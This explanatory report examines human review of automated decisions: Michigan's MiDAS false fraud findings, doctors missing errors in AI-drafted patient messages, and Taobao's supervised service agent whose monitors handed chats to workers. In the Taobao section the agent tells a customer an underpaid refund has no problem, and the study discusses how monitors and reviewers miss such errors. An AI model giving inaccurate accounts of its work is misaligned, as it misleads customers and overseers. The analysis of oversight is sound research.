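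The February statement listed a penalty of $15,928, exactly four times $3,982. The two amounts add up to $19,910, so the alleged overpayment was $3,982 and the penalty made up 80% of the demand. The $40.59 in interest was about 1% of the alleged overpayment, and ten such charges would have added only about $400. The demand was therefore large from the first day, but Bauserman's own loss grew later, when the agency began to collect. The agency voided the findings 301 days after issuing them and 21 days after he sued. In mid-October he was still waiting for his refunds, which the agency eventually returned.

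Wage deductions would have made each month of delay more expensive. Suppose a claimant takes home $2,000 a month and the agency demands $20,000 ($4,000 in benefits and a $16,000 penalty). If it takes a quarter of her pay, she is $3,000 short after six months and $6,000 short after a year. If we also count how long she goes without each dollar, the harm grows roughly with the square of the delay, as in the quadratic model from the opening section.

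Ignoring interest, the deductions would repay the benefits in eight months, but the penalty would extend them to 40 months. Unless cancelled, deductions that began in January 2014 would run until April 2017, 20 months after the agency stopped issuing automated findings. The complaint argues that the agency collected penalties from wages even though Michigan law never allowed it to.

### How many findings were wrong

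The most widely quoted error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, which covered cases that MiDAS had decided without staff. The agency reviewed 22,427 cases, overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). The rate is correct for those cases, but they were fewer than half of the 53,633 that MiDAS flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The agency's final review gave a lower rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results for people who had not appealed:

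| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The announcement does not explain why the number of cases decided by software alone rose from 22,427 to 40,195. If the 40,195 cases include all of the 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the added cases.

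A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. This is hard to assess from its interim figures for cases with staff involvement. The agency attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged quarterly wages, which it threw out unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so in many of these cases nobody established whether there had been an overpayment. Even if there had been one, the accusation was unsupported, because fraud requires intent.

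Results on appeal were similar. The Michigan Auditor General examined the system in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would overstate the error rate. But the agency also reversed most of the findings that nobody had appealed.

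The 44% reversal rate is a warning to firms that plan to rely on human review. It is much lower than 85%, but we can't tell how much of the difference staff made, since the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted that the plaintiffs' cases may not have been fully automated. It held that the agency had still applied its logic trees, the fixed rules in MiDAS, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not respond. Human review can't correct a mistake in the software's rules if reviewers have to follow those rules too.

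### Why the errors went unrecognised

Judges saw the errors only one case at a time. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%. A judge who threw out a finding helped that claimant but left the rule in place for everyone else. Discovering the pattern required someone at the agency to add up the decisions. Appeals were also slow, and the backlog of all unemployment cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their cases, told FOX 17 that advocates had been telling the agency "the whole time" that its findings had no merit.

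Most wrong findings never reached a judge. When a claimant did not answer, the agency's records showed a completed fraud case, whether the person had cheated or had only stopped logging in. The growth of the agency's penalty and interest fund also looked like success. The Small Business Association of Michigan cites a legislative estimate that the fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Someone should have asked whether fraud had really increased that much, but the total alone could not show whether MiDAS was catching more fraud or making more false accusations.

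The agency's announcements mention no check of a sample of findings against the facts before the 2016 review. If 85% of automated findings were unsound, a reviewer who investigated just ten at random in the first month would have expected to find eight or nine bad ones. Reading the files would not have been enough, because a typical file might contain averaged wages and an unanswered questionnaire, both of which pointed to fraud. The reviewer would have needed to telephone the claimant or ask the employer for weekly wages. FOX 17 (2016) reported that state auditors, in a second audit that April, told the agency to gather more information before finding fraud and to explain its accusations better.

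### Stopping the notices and repairing the damage

In May 2015, Luke Shaefer of the University of Michigan and Steve Gray, who ran the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, complained to the U.S. Department of Labor that Michigan's unemployment agency was charging many innocent people with fraud. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings that August. Its later announcements give the date but no reason, so we do not know how much outside pressure contributed. On October 1, the Department of Labor told states not to make fraud findings with automated systems unless staff took part.

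The agency then agreed to more specific reforms when it settled a federal lawsuit (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, and the agency would send findings by post as well as email. It would obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and it would not collect money while an appeal was pending, so that a wrong finding would do less damage.

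Correcting past findings took much longer. The results of the first review became public in December 2016, 16 months after the automated findings stopped, and by then the agency had repaid $5.4 million. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman who had requested that review, called on the agency to check the remaining cases too. In January 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reported that staff had finished about 7,000 of the remaining 30,000. By early May they had finished 14,454, a pace of roughly 450 a week since January. At that pace, all 62,784 cases in the final count would have taken more than two and a half years. The agency sped up and finished in August 2017, two years after it stopped the automated findings.

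The agency then owed $20.8 million in refunds. Few of the people it cleared later in the review were due anything, because it had often collected nothing from them. It owed a refund in only 13% of the cases with staff involvement that it had reversed by May 2017. Some people had also faced criminal charges. Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state had dropped charges against 186 people the month before the review ended.

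Bauserman's class action sought damages as well as refunds, and the agency argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Michigan's Court of Appeals agreed in 2017, ruling that the six-month deadline ran from the original notice. Under that ruling, claimants who never saw a notice could have lost the right to sue before they knew anything was wrong. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the deadline ran from when the state took the money. In 2022 it held that people wrongly accused of fraud could seek money from the state (Detroit Free Press, *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash*, 2022).

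The two sides announced a $20 million settlement that October. The state expected to pay claimants by September 2023, but the court did not approve the settlement until late January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), almost eight and a half years after the automated findings stopped. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, so the average was roughly $6,700 each before any deductions.

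That is a small fraction of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed. State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number who could claim. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), a claimant qualified only if the agency first collected money from her on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Someone whose wages the agency had been taking since early 2014 might get a refund through the agency's own review but could not share in the settlement, even though she had gone without her money longer.

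## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients

Michigan's investigators may have missed errors because they had to follow the same rules as the software. Doctors who use AI to answer patients have much more freedom. A language model drafts each reply, and a doctor or nurse with years of medical training must approve it and can change every word before it goes out. Even so, doctors in one experiment let through about two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

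### From draft to reply

Patients write to their clinics through a portal, a secure website attached to their medical records. Nearly 90% of US health systems have one, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The COVID-19 pandemic increased the number of messages by 157%, and the number has stayed high since. Epic, which sells medical record software, has responded by adding AI drafts to In-Basket, the inbox where clinicians read these messages (*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, 2026). More than 100 health systems use AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

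When a patient sends a message, the software passes it to a language model, often with details from the patient's record, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician can send the draft as it is, edit it, or write a new reply. The patient has to wait for someone to read the draft, but she would also have had to wait for a reply written without AI.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging* (2025), which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics describes:

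- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five noticed what was missing from the reply about the child. The doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

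Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 13 doctors missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has found the error, and a firm that counts edits to check whether its reviewers are paying attention could easily overestimate how many errors they catch.

If 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed an error, five to seven caught it, so reviewer sensitivity was 25% to 35%. This estimate is rough. For an error that seven doctors caught, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%, and four errors cannot represent everything that might go wrong in a reply. Biro and colleagues also counted corrections, whereas sensitivity here means noticing an error, so a doctor who noticed an error but corrected it badly would count as having missed it.

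It isn't clear whether doctors would do better or worse with real patients. They might take more care when a mistake could hurt someone, and they often know the patient. But four errors in 18 drafts is 22%, probably far above the rate of serious errors doctors see in practice, and people tend to watch less closely for rare problems. For comparison, Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reported in 2024 that 7% of drafts by GPT-4, now an old model, were unsafe if left unedited.

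Reviewers have done much better in some other medical settings. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to spot than a well-written paragraph about the wrong illness. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually identified the invented details in an AI system's answers. General cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of the answers and often described them as mild. That count seems to depend on what they noticed, so it could leave out errors that everyone missed.

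### What a gate with 30% sensitivity stops

Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong, as in the opening section's examples, and that reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones:

share sent wrong = 5% × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5%

If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 15, then 35 wrong messages go out, or 3.5% of the total. Across Biro and colleagues' range, the share is 3.25% to 3.75%. A firm could get the same 3.5% without reviewers by using a model that makes 30% fewer errors.

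The cost per error caught also rises, from $20 in the opening section to about $33, if reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 50%. Both figures assume that review time costs 50 cents a minute, and a doctor's time costs much more.

These calculations treat every error as separate. Doctors' review could work much better against a fault that repeats, such as outdated vaccination guidance that appears in every relevant draft. If each doctor has an independent 30% chance of catching it, an average of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, wrong replies go out before one does. If that doctor reports the fault and someone fixes it, very few patients receive the wrong guidance. But if she only corrects her own draft, the next doctor gets the same error and probably sends it.

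The calculation for repeated faults is optimistic, since an error that fools one doctor is likely to fool others, but it is still a good reason to give reviewers an easy way to report errors. Hu and colleagues describe an early pilot that let clinicians mark drafts with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down could serve as an alert if someone responsible for the system read it the same day, and a comment box would help that person tell a dangerous error from an irritating tone.

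### Time spent on drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them between October 2023 and August 2024. This figure probably counts only messages that got a reply. 80% of messages got none, so if the figure counted every message, staff would have used a draft in almost every reply they wrote. The software also wrote drafts for the unanswered messages, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

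Response times were 6.76% shorter with AI drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the reduction at about 20 seconds, which implies that a reply normally took about five minutes. It adds that reviewing and editing the drafts might cancel out the gain.

Earlier pilots found no time savings. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that Stanford clinicians used 20% of drafts and spent as long as before on reading and writing, although they reported less exhaustion. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't let a clinic answer more patients. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at the University of California San Diego spent longer reading, spent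 no less time replying, and sent longer replies.

Drafts are less dangerous when doctors use few of them. A doctor who ignores a wrong draft and writes her own reply protects the patient from the error, even if she never noticed it. If doctors use 19.4% of drafts and choose them without regard to quality, the share of all drafts that go out wrong falls from 3.5% to about 0.7%, though the replies doctors write themselves may contain other mistakes. In the pilot with thumbs up and down, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. By contrast, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent over a third of the erroneous drafts untouched. Doctors in a clinic may be more selective than doctors in an experiment asked to work through 18 drafts.

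A company that wants to save labour has the opposite aim, because it needs its staff to use most of the drafts. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. An answer took an average of 52.0 seconds from scratch and 27.9 seconds with a draft. When a surgeon changed the draft, however, the answer took 50.2 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. The surgeons left 76% of drafts unchanged and, based on these averages, spent about 21 seconds on each. Nearly all of the time saved therefore came from drafts they did not edit.

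The surgeons also tried telling the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. They found this less tiring, but an answer that needed changes took 85.3 seconds, and two answers took seven rounds of instructions each. One surgeon explained that a long draft contains several points, each of which may need its own correction.

Human review that misses many errors can still produce better messages than staff write unaided, if the drafts are good enough. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of the drafts edited directly. The answers written from scratch were short, averaging about 90 characters, and sometimes left out important warnings. One told a patient to resume daily activities after surgery without saying which ones to avoid.

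Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the work of editing on a larger scale. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, used most of them to train models, and compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies on smaller test sets. They calculated two shares:

- *Precision* is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, so the clinician would delete the rest.
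- *Recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, so the clinician would have to write the rest.

On 100 partly synthetic messages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician who wanted to turn the draft into her own reply would delete about 80% of it and then write 57% of the reply herself. Seegmiller and colleagues combine precision and recall into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in edits. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. Much of the editing therefore seems to come from differences between doctors, and a low score doesn't mean the draft was wrong.

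Dartmouth's press release about this research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply. This is plausible, but Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, and the hospital network did not let them use their models on live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors edit less than 30% of the text. Sharma and colleagues' timings suggest that even 30% may be too much, since their surgeons saved almost no time on the drafts they changed.

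### Why doctors miss errors

Biro and colleagues' first explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that measures the effect more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

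Training doctors to use AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, diagnosed six written cases. Half of them could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice. The other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so some of this gap may reflect the loss of good advice in those three cases rather than doctors following the errors.

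Fluent writing may make overreliance worse, because a confident, well-organised reply looks like an expert wrote it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. Doctors may also agree with a draft because it fits what they already suspected, or find it harder to think of another diagnosis once they have read a reasonable one.

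The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' experiment described a milder form of overreliance. One draft told patients that they could wash their hair a week after surgery. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the difference, so being better at spotting errors would not have helped. A firm could have the same problem if its staff approve replies that are nearly right, especially about deadlines and prices, where a small difference can cost the customer money.

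Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a doctor reads 19 good ones for every bad one. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing mostly good drafts made their doctors less vigilant, even though 22% of the drafts contained errors. By the same reasoning, sensitivity could fall as models improve. A much better model would still be better overall, because a model that is wrong 2% of the time sends fewer wrong messages, even without review, than the 3.5% in the example above. But a firm that changes its model cannot assume that its earlier measurements of reviewers still hold.

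Time pressure makes these problems worse. Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload among the likely causes of the missed errors, and many doctors adopt the drafts because they have too many messages. One of the Indian surgeons called the long drafts "a maze of information". If a doctor needs to save time, checking the draft against the patient's record is the easiest step to skip.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to find because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, a reviewer has to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there. In the reply about the child with ketoacidosis, the advice on stomach viruses could have been accurate for a different child. To find the error, a doctor had to reread the patient's message and work out how she would have answered it without the draft.

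AI drafts seem especially likely to omit questions. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without extra guidance did in 2% of drafts. In an example from Dartmouth's press release, a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

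### Helping reviewers catch more

One approach is to show the reviewer what might be missing. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for AI summaries of medical documents. It scores each sentence in the original document for how important it is and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, and highlights the sentence in blue if both scores are high enough. It highlights sentences in the summary in red if the original doesn't seem to support them.

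The cut-off for each score determines how many omissions the program misses. For each document, Bedi and colleagues calculate:

missed share = omissions not highlighted / all omissions

They then choose cut-offs on a set of labelled documents so that, with 95% confidence, the average missed share for similar documents is at most 15%. Lower cut-offs would miss fewer omissions but highlight more text. Even at 15%, the program highlighted about 236 sentences per long hospital discharge record, or 66% of the text, so a doctor might as well read the whole record. For short X-ray reports, it highlighted about two sentences each.

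In 75 test reviews, the share of omissions that doctors found on their own rose from 50.4% without highlights to 60.3% with them, and the reviews took no longer. Bedi and colleagues also report a rise to 79.0%, but this figure seems to include omissions that the program highlighted and the doctors did not separately identify. All three reviewers were clinicians and co-authors of the paper, so the improvement needs an independent test. If a similar tool raised the share of faulty drafts that doctors catch from 30% to 40%, the share of patient messages sent with errors would fall only from 3.5% to 3%.

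Omissions may also be harder to highlight in a reply than in a summary. A good summary repeats the important parts of the original, but a good reply often contains something that neither the patient nor the record mentioned, such as an instruction to go to hospital at once. The program might still highlight the child's symptoms as something the draft ignored, which could be enough to make a doctor pause.

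*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks drafted replies for errors. The program gives an LLM judge the patient's message, the draft, and up to five similar earlier messages with the replies that clinicians sent. The judge then checks the draft for 59 types of error. On 100 real drafts from Stanford, the program found 58% of the errors that a physician had labelled, up from 29% without the earlier replies. But it also produced 75 wrong labels alongside 59 correct ones, and a doctor who saw that many false alarms might soon stop reading the labels.

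If doctors acted on every correct label, and if the program and the doctors missed errors independently, together they would miss 0.42 × 0.70, or about 30%, of the wrong drafts. The share sent with errors would fall from 3.5% to about 1.5%. Both assumptions are optimistic, and Chen and colleagues tested the program without doctors using it. Their result also depends on one physician's judgment.

Linked sources could help doctors catch factual errors. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a program that checks AI-written medical text against the patient's record and tells clinicians which statements may be wrong and why. Reviewers should be more willing to check the record if they can open the relevant line with one click, but we still need a trial that compares how many errors doctors catch with and without such links. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for a link, which lets the doctor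 check the claim herself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

There is better evidence for a simple warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. Because the same doctors got both the light and the accuracy figure, the trial can't separate their effects. It also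 tested diagnosis, which doctors expect to think hard about. The effect might be smaller when they have already reviewed many messages that evening.

A clinic could plant errors in drafts to measure its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. The software would occasionally show a doctor a draft with a known mistake, record whether she corrected it, and tell her afterwards. This would also give doctors a reason to expect errors even when the model rarely makes them. If true sensitivity is around 30%, the clinic would need about 80 planted errors to measure it to within ten percentage points, or eight for each of ten doctors. Biro and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can measure review, but it did not test whether they improve it. With live messages, the software would have to block every planted draft from being sent, because on Biro and colleagues' figures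 about two-thirds of the errors would otherwise reach patients.

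## Alibaba's field experiment with supervised service agents

In August 2024, Alibaba's online marketplace Taobao tested an AI agent that wrote to customers directly while a customer service worker followed the conversation and could take it over. Unlike doctors who review AI drafts before patients see them, the workers did not approve messages in advance, so much depended on how soon they stepped in and how much they could still fix.

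Earlier that year, Taobao's software had drafted a summary of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which a worker could send on, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The agent that sent its own messages followed in May. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a professor at Tuck, and her co-authors analysed the August experiment in a working paper.

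### How the agent and its monitors worked

Software first sorted incoming chats into those the agent could attempt and those that went straight to a person. Only 5.8% of the chats in the study were eligible for the agent.

The agent ran on a large language model. It identified the type of problem by checking the customer's order and earlier chats and asking the customer questions. It then followed the standard operating procedure for that type, a fixed set of actions and reply templates.

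Two monitors followed each of these chats. One checked the customer's wording for frustration and other negative emotions. The other tracked what the customer wanted and checked whether it had changed to something the agent couldn't handle. If either monitor detected a high risk of failure, the software handed the chat to the worker, who had to finish it. The worker could also follow the agent's chats on a separate screen and take one over without waiting for an alert.

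Neither monitor checked whether the agent's statements were true. In one chat that Lu and her co-authors reproduce, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. The customer kept asking about the money. A worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The researchers later had a language model score the negativity of the customer's messages from 1 to 5. None scored above 2, so an emotion monitor would have had little to detect even though the complaint was valid.

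### What changed when workers supervised the agent

The experiment ran from August 15 to August 31, 2024, with 647 workers. Of these, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise the agent on eligible chats and handle all their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, apparently including those from the two weeks before the experiment, which served as a baseline. Lu and her co-authors compared the change in the supervisors' results with the change in the other workers' over the same days. Taobao labelled both groups' chats as eligible or ineligible, so the comparison is between chats of the same kind.

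On eligible chats, average duration fell by 16.8% and customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. There was no statistically significant change in repeat contacts, in which a customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Because workers were randomly assigned to supervise the agent, the new arrangement very probably caused the shorter chats and lower ratings.

The result for repeat contacts does not establish that the agent solved problems as often as people did. The best estimate is a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The usual rate was 43%, so even the upper end of the interval would be a moderate increase.

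The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong messages, because the researchers did not measure whether the agent's statements were correct. The case of the headphones customer from the opening section would probably have counted as a success on all three measures.

The supervisors' ineligible chats, which the agent did not handle, improved slightly. Their ratings rose by 0.091 points, and they became 1.8% shorter. Lu and her co-authors attribute this to workers paying more attention to those chats. Workers had about three chats open at once, and when the agent was handling one, they switched away from the others less often. Their time away from each ineligible chat fell by about six seconds.

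A rough calculation supports this explanation. The average worker had about 45 chats a day, of which two or three were eligible. A chat normally took 248 seconds of a worker's active time, so if the agent had done all the work on the eligible chats, it would have freed about 11 minutes a day, or 15 seconds for each of the other chats. Workers had to take over many of the agent's chats, so six seconds is believable. It is harder to believe that six seconds of attention alone raised ratings by 0.091 points. Some of the gain may have come from the novelty of the arrangement, which could wear off after 17 days.

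The small gain matters because it applied to so many chats. Averaged over everything the supervisors did, it slightly outweighed the loss on eligible chats, although the overall change in ratings was not statistically significant. The balance would shift if Taobao gave the agent more work. If both effects stayed the same size and a share *s* of chats were eligible, the average change in rating would be:

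change = 0.091 × (1 − *s*) − 0.412 × *s*

This falls to zero when *s* is about 18%. A firm that finds average satisfaction has held up in a small pilot could therefore be wrong to expect the same after it expands the agent's role.

### Handovers and their results

Lu and her co-authors also grouped the agent's chats by what led the worker to take over, if anything did. An *emotional escalation* followed an alert about the customer's frustration or doubts, and a *technical escalation* followed an alert that the request was beyond the agent. They compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone.

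| Type of chat | Share | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

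*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Duration has two columns because the researchers analysed its natural logarithm and reported the coefficients as percentages. This approximation becomes less accurate as changes get larger. A coefficient of 0.408 means that duration was multiplied by e^0.408, or about 1.50, a rise of about 50% rather than 40.8%. The reported fall of 16.8% for all eligible chats is closer to 15.5%.

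Technical escalations took longer, but customers rated them about as highly as chats that a person handled from the start. Emotional escalations had the worst results on all three measures.

All of the reduction in duration came from the 35% of chats that the agent finished alone, nearly three-quarters of which were about payments. A longer chat doesn't necessarily mean more work for the worker, though, because the agent handled part of it. After taking over, workers exchanged 5 to 5.5 rounds of messages with the customer, compared with 7.24 rounds in the average chat. If an eligible chat would have taken a person 7.24 rounds, the agent roughly halved the number of rounds workers had to handle on eligible chats. This estimate doesn't include the time they spent watching.

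Chats that the agent finished alone also accounted for most of the drop in ratings, about two-thirds, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Even if emotional escalations had gone as well as ordinary chats, most of the drop would have remained. These shares come from multiplying the change in rating for each of the four types of chat by that type's share of chats. The results add up to a drop of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the main analysis.

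### Why emotional escalations went badly

Lu and her co-authors think the emotional alerts came too late. They tended to come towards the end of a chat, after the customer's messages had become much more negative, whereas technical alerts and workers' own interventions came far earlier. According to the published averages, workers handled 5.1 rounds of messages after an emotional alert, or about 43% of the chat, so the agent must have handled roughly seven rounds before it. The agent had handled about three rounds before a technical alert.

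The researchers suggest that by then workers had less chance of salvaging the conversation, and that they responded by trying less hard. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model used to grade their messages rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of technical ones. It also gave them lower marks in emotional escalations for seeking information and offering solutions, though not for empathy. Lu and her co-authors compare this to *learned helplessness*, the psychological term for giving up because one believes that nothing one does will help.

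The evidence that workers made less effort is suggestive but thin. One message fewer in ten is a small difference, and the number of rounds was nearly the same. The researchers also point out that workers handled a smaller share of the whole chat after emotional escalations, but that share would be smaller even if workers tried just as hard, because the agent had already handled so many rounds. Workers may also have asked for less information because customers had already given their order numbers and explained the problem.

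Learned helplessness seems a particularly uncertain explanation. There were 972 emotional escalations before matching, or about three per supervisor over the 17-day experiment, which seems too few for anyone to learn that effort is useless. Workers might have learned it from angry customers in their ordinary chats or from the agent's first months in use, but this can't be checked from the chat logs, which record only what workers wrote.

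What a firm should do depends on which explanation is correct. If workers give up on customers they could still have helped, training or better incentives might be enough. Tuck School of Business reports that Lu recommends both, along with more recognition, for workers who specialise in these chats. If the customer has already made up her mind, extra effort will achieve little, and the firm needs to hand the chat over sooner.

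### How much of the damage came from delay

The experiment randomized which workers supervised the agent, but not which chats ended in an emotional escalation. Customers who lose patience easily would be more likely to trigger the alert, and might have given a human low ratings too.

The researchers tried to deal with this by matching each of the agent's chats to one in the other group with a similar topic, customer and worker, and with a first message of similar tone and urgency. The matches were close. On a scale from 1 to 5, negativity in the first message averaged 1.73 in the emotional escalations and 1.67 in the chats they were matched with. Customers in technical escalations started out slightly more negative, at 1.84. This is good evidence that most customers in emotional escalations did not arrive angry, but it does not show that the agent made them angry, because a person can be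 calm in her first message and still be quick to lose patience.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against splitting an experiment's results into groups based on something that happened after the treatment began. They found this or a related practice in nearly half of the 75 experimental studies they examined from leading political science journals. The resulting error can be any size and in either direction.

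A made-up example shows how this could affect the emotional escalations. Suppose that one customer in ten loses patience no matter who serves them and gives a rating of 2, everyone else gives a 4, and the agent has no effect on ratings. The emotion monitor picks out the impatient customers, so the emotional escalations average 2. The matched chats with human workers begin with the same kinds of first message but include the normal mix of customers, so they average 3.8. The agent would wrongly appear to lower ratings by 1.8 points.

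In the same example, chats without escalation would contain only patient customers and would average 4, which is 0.2 points better than the matched chats. If Taobao's monitors worked in roughly this way, they had already removed many of the unhappiest customers from the chats without escalation, so the true loss could be even larger than the 0.858 points measured in those chats.

Customers rated only about 17% of all chats, and 23% of those in the comparison for emotional escalations. If angry customers are more likely to leave a rating, the loss of 0.928 points may overstate the drop in satisfaction for the average customer in that group.

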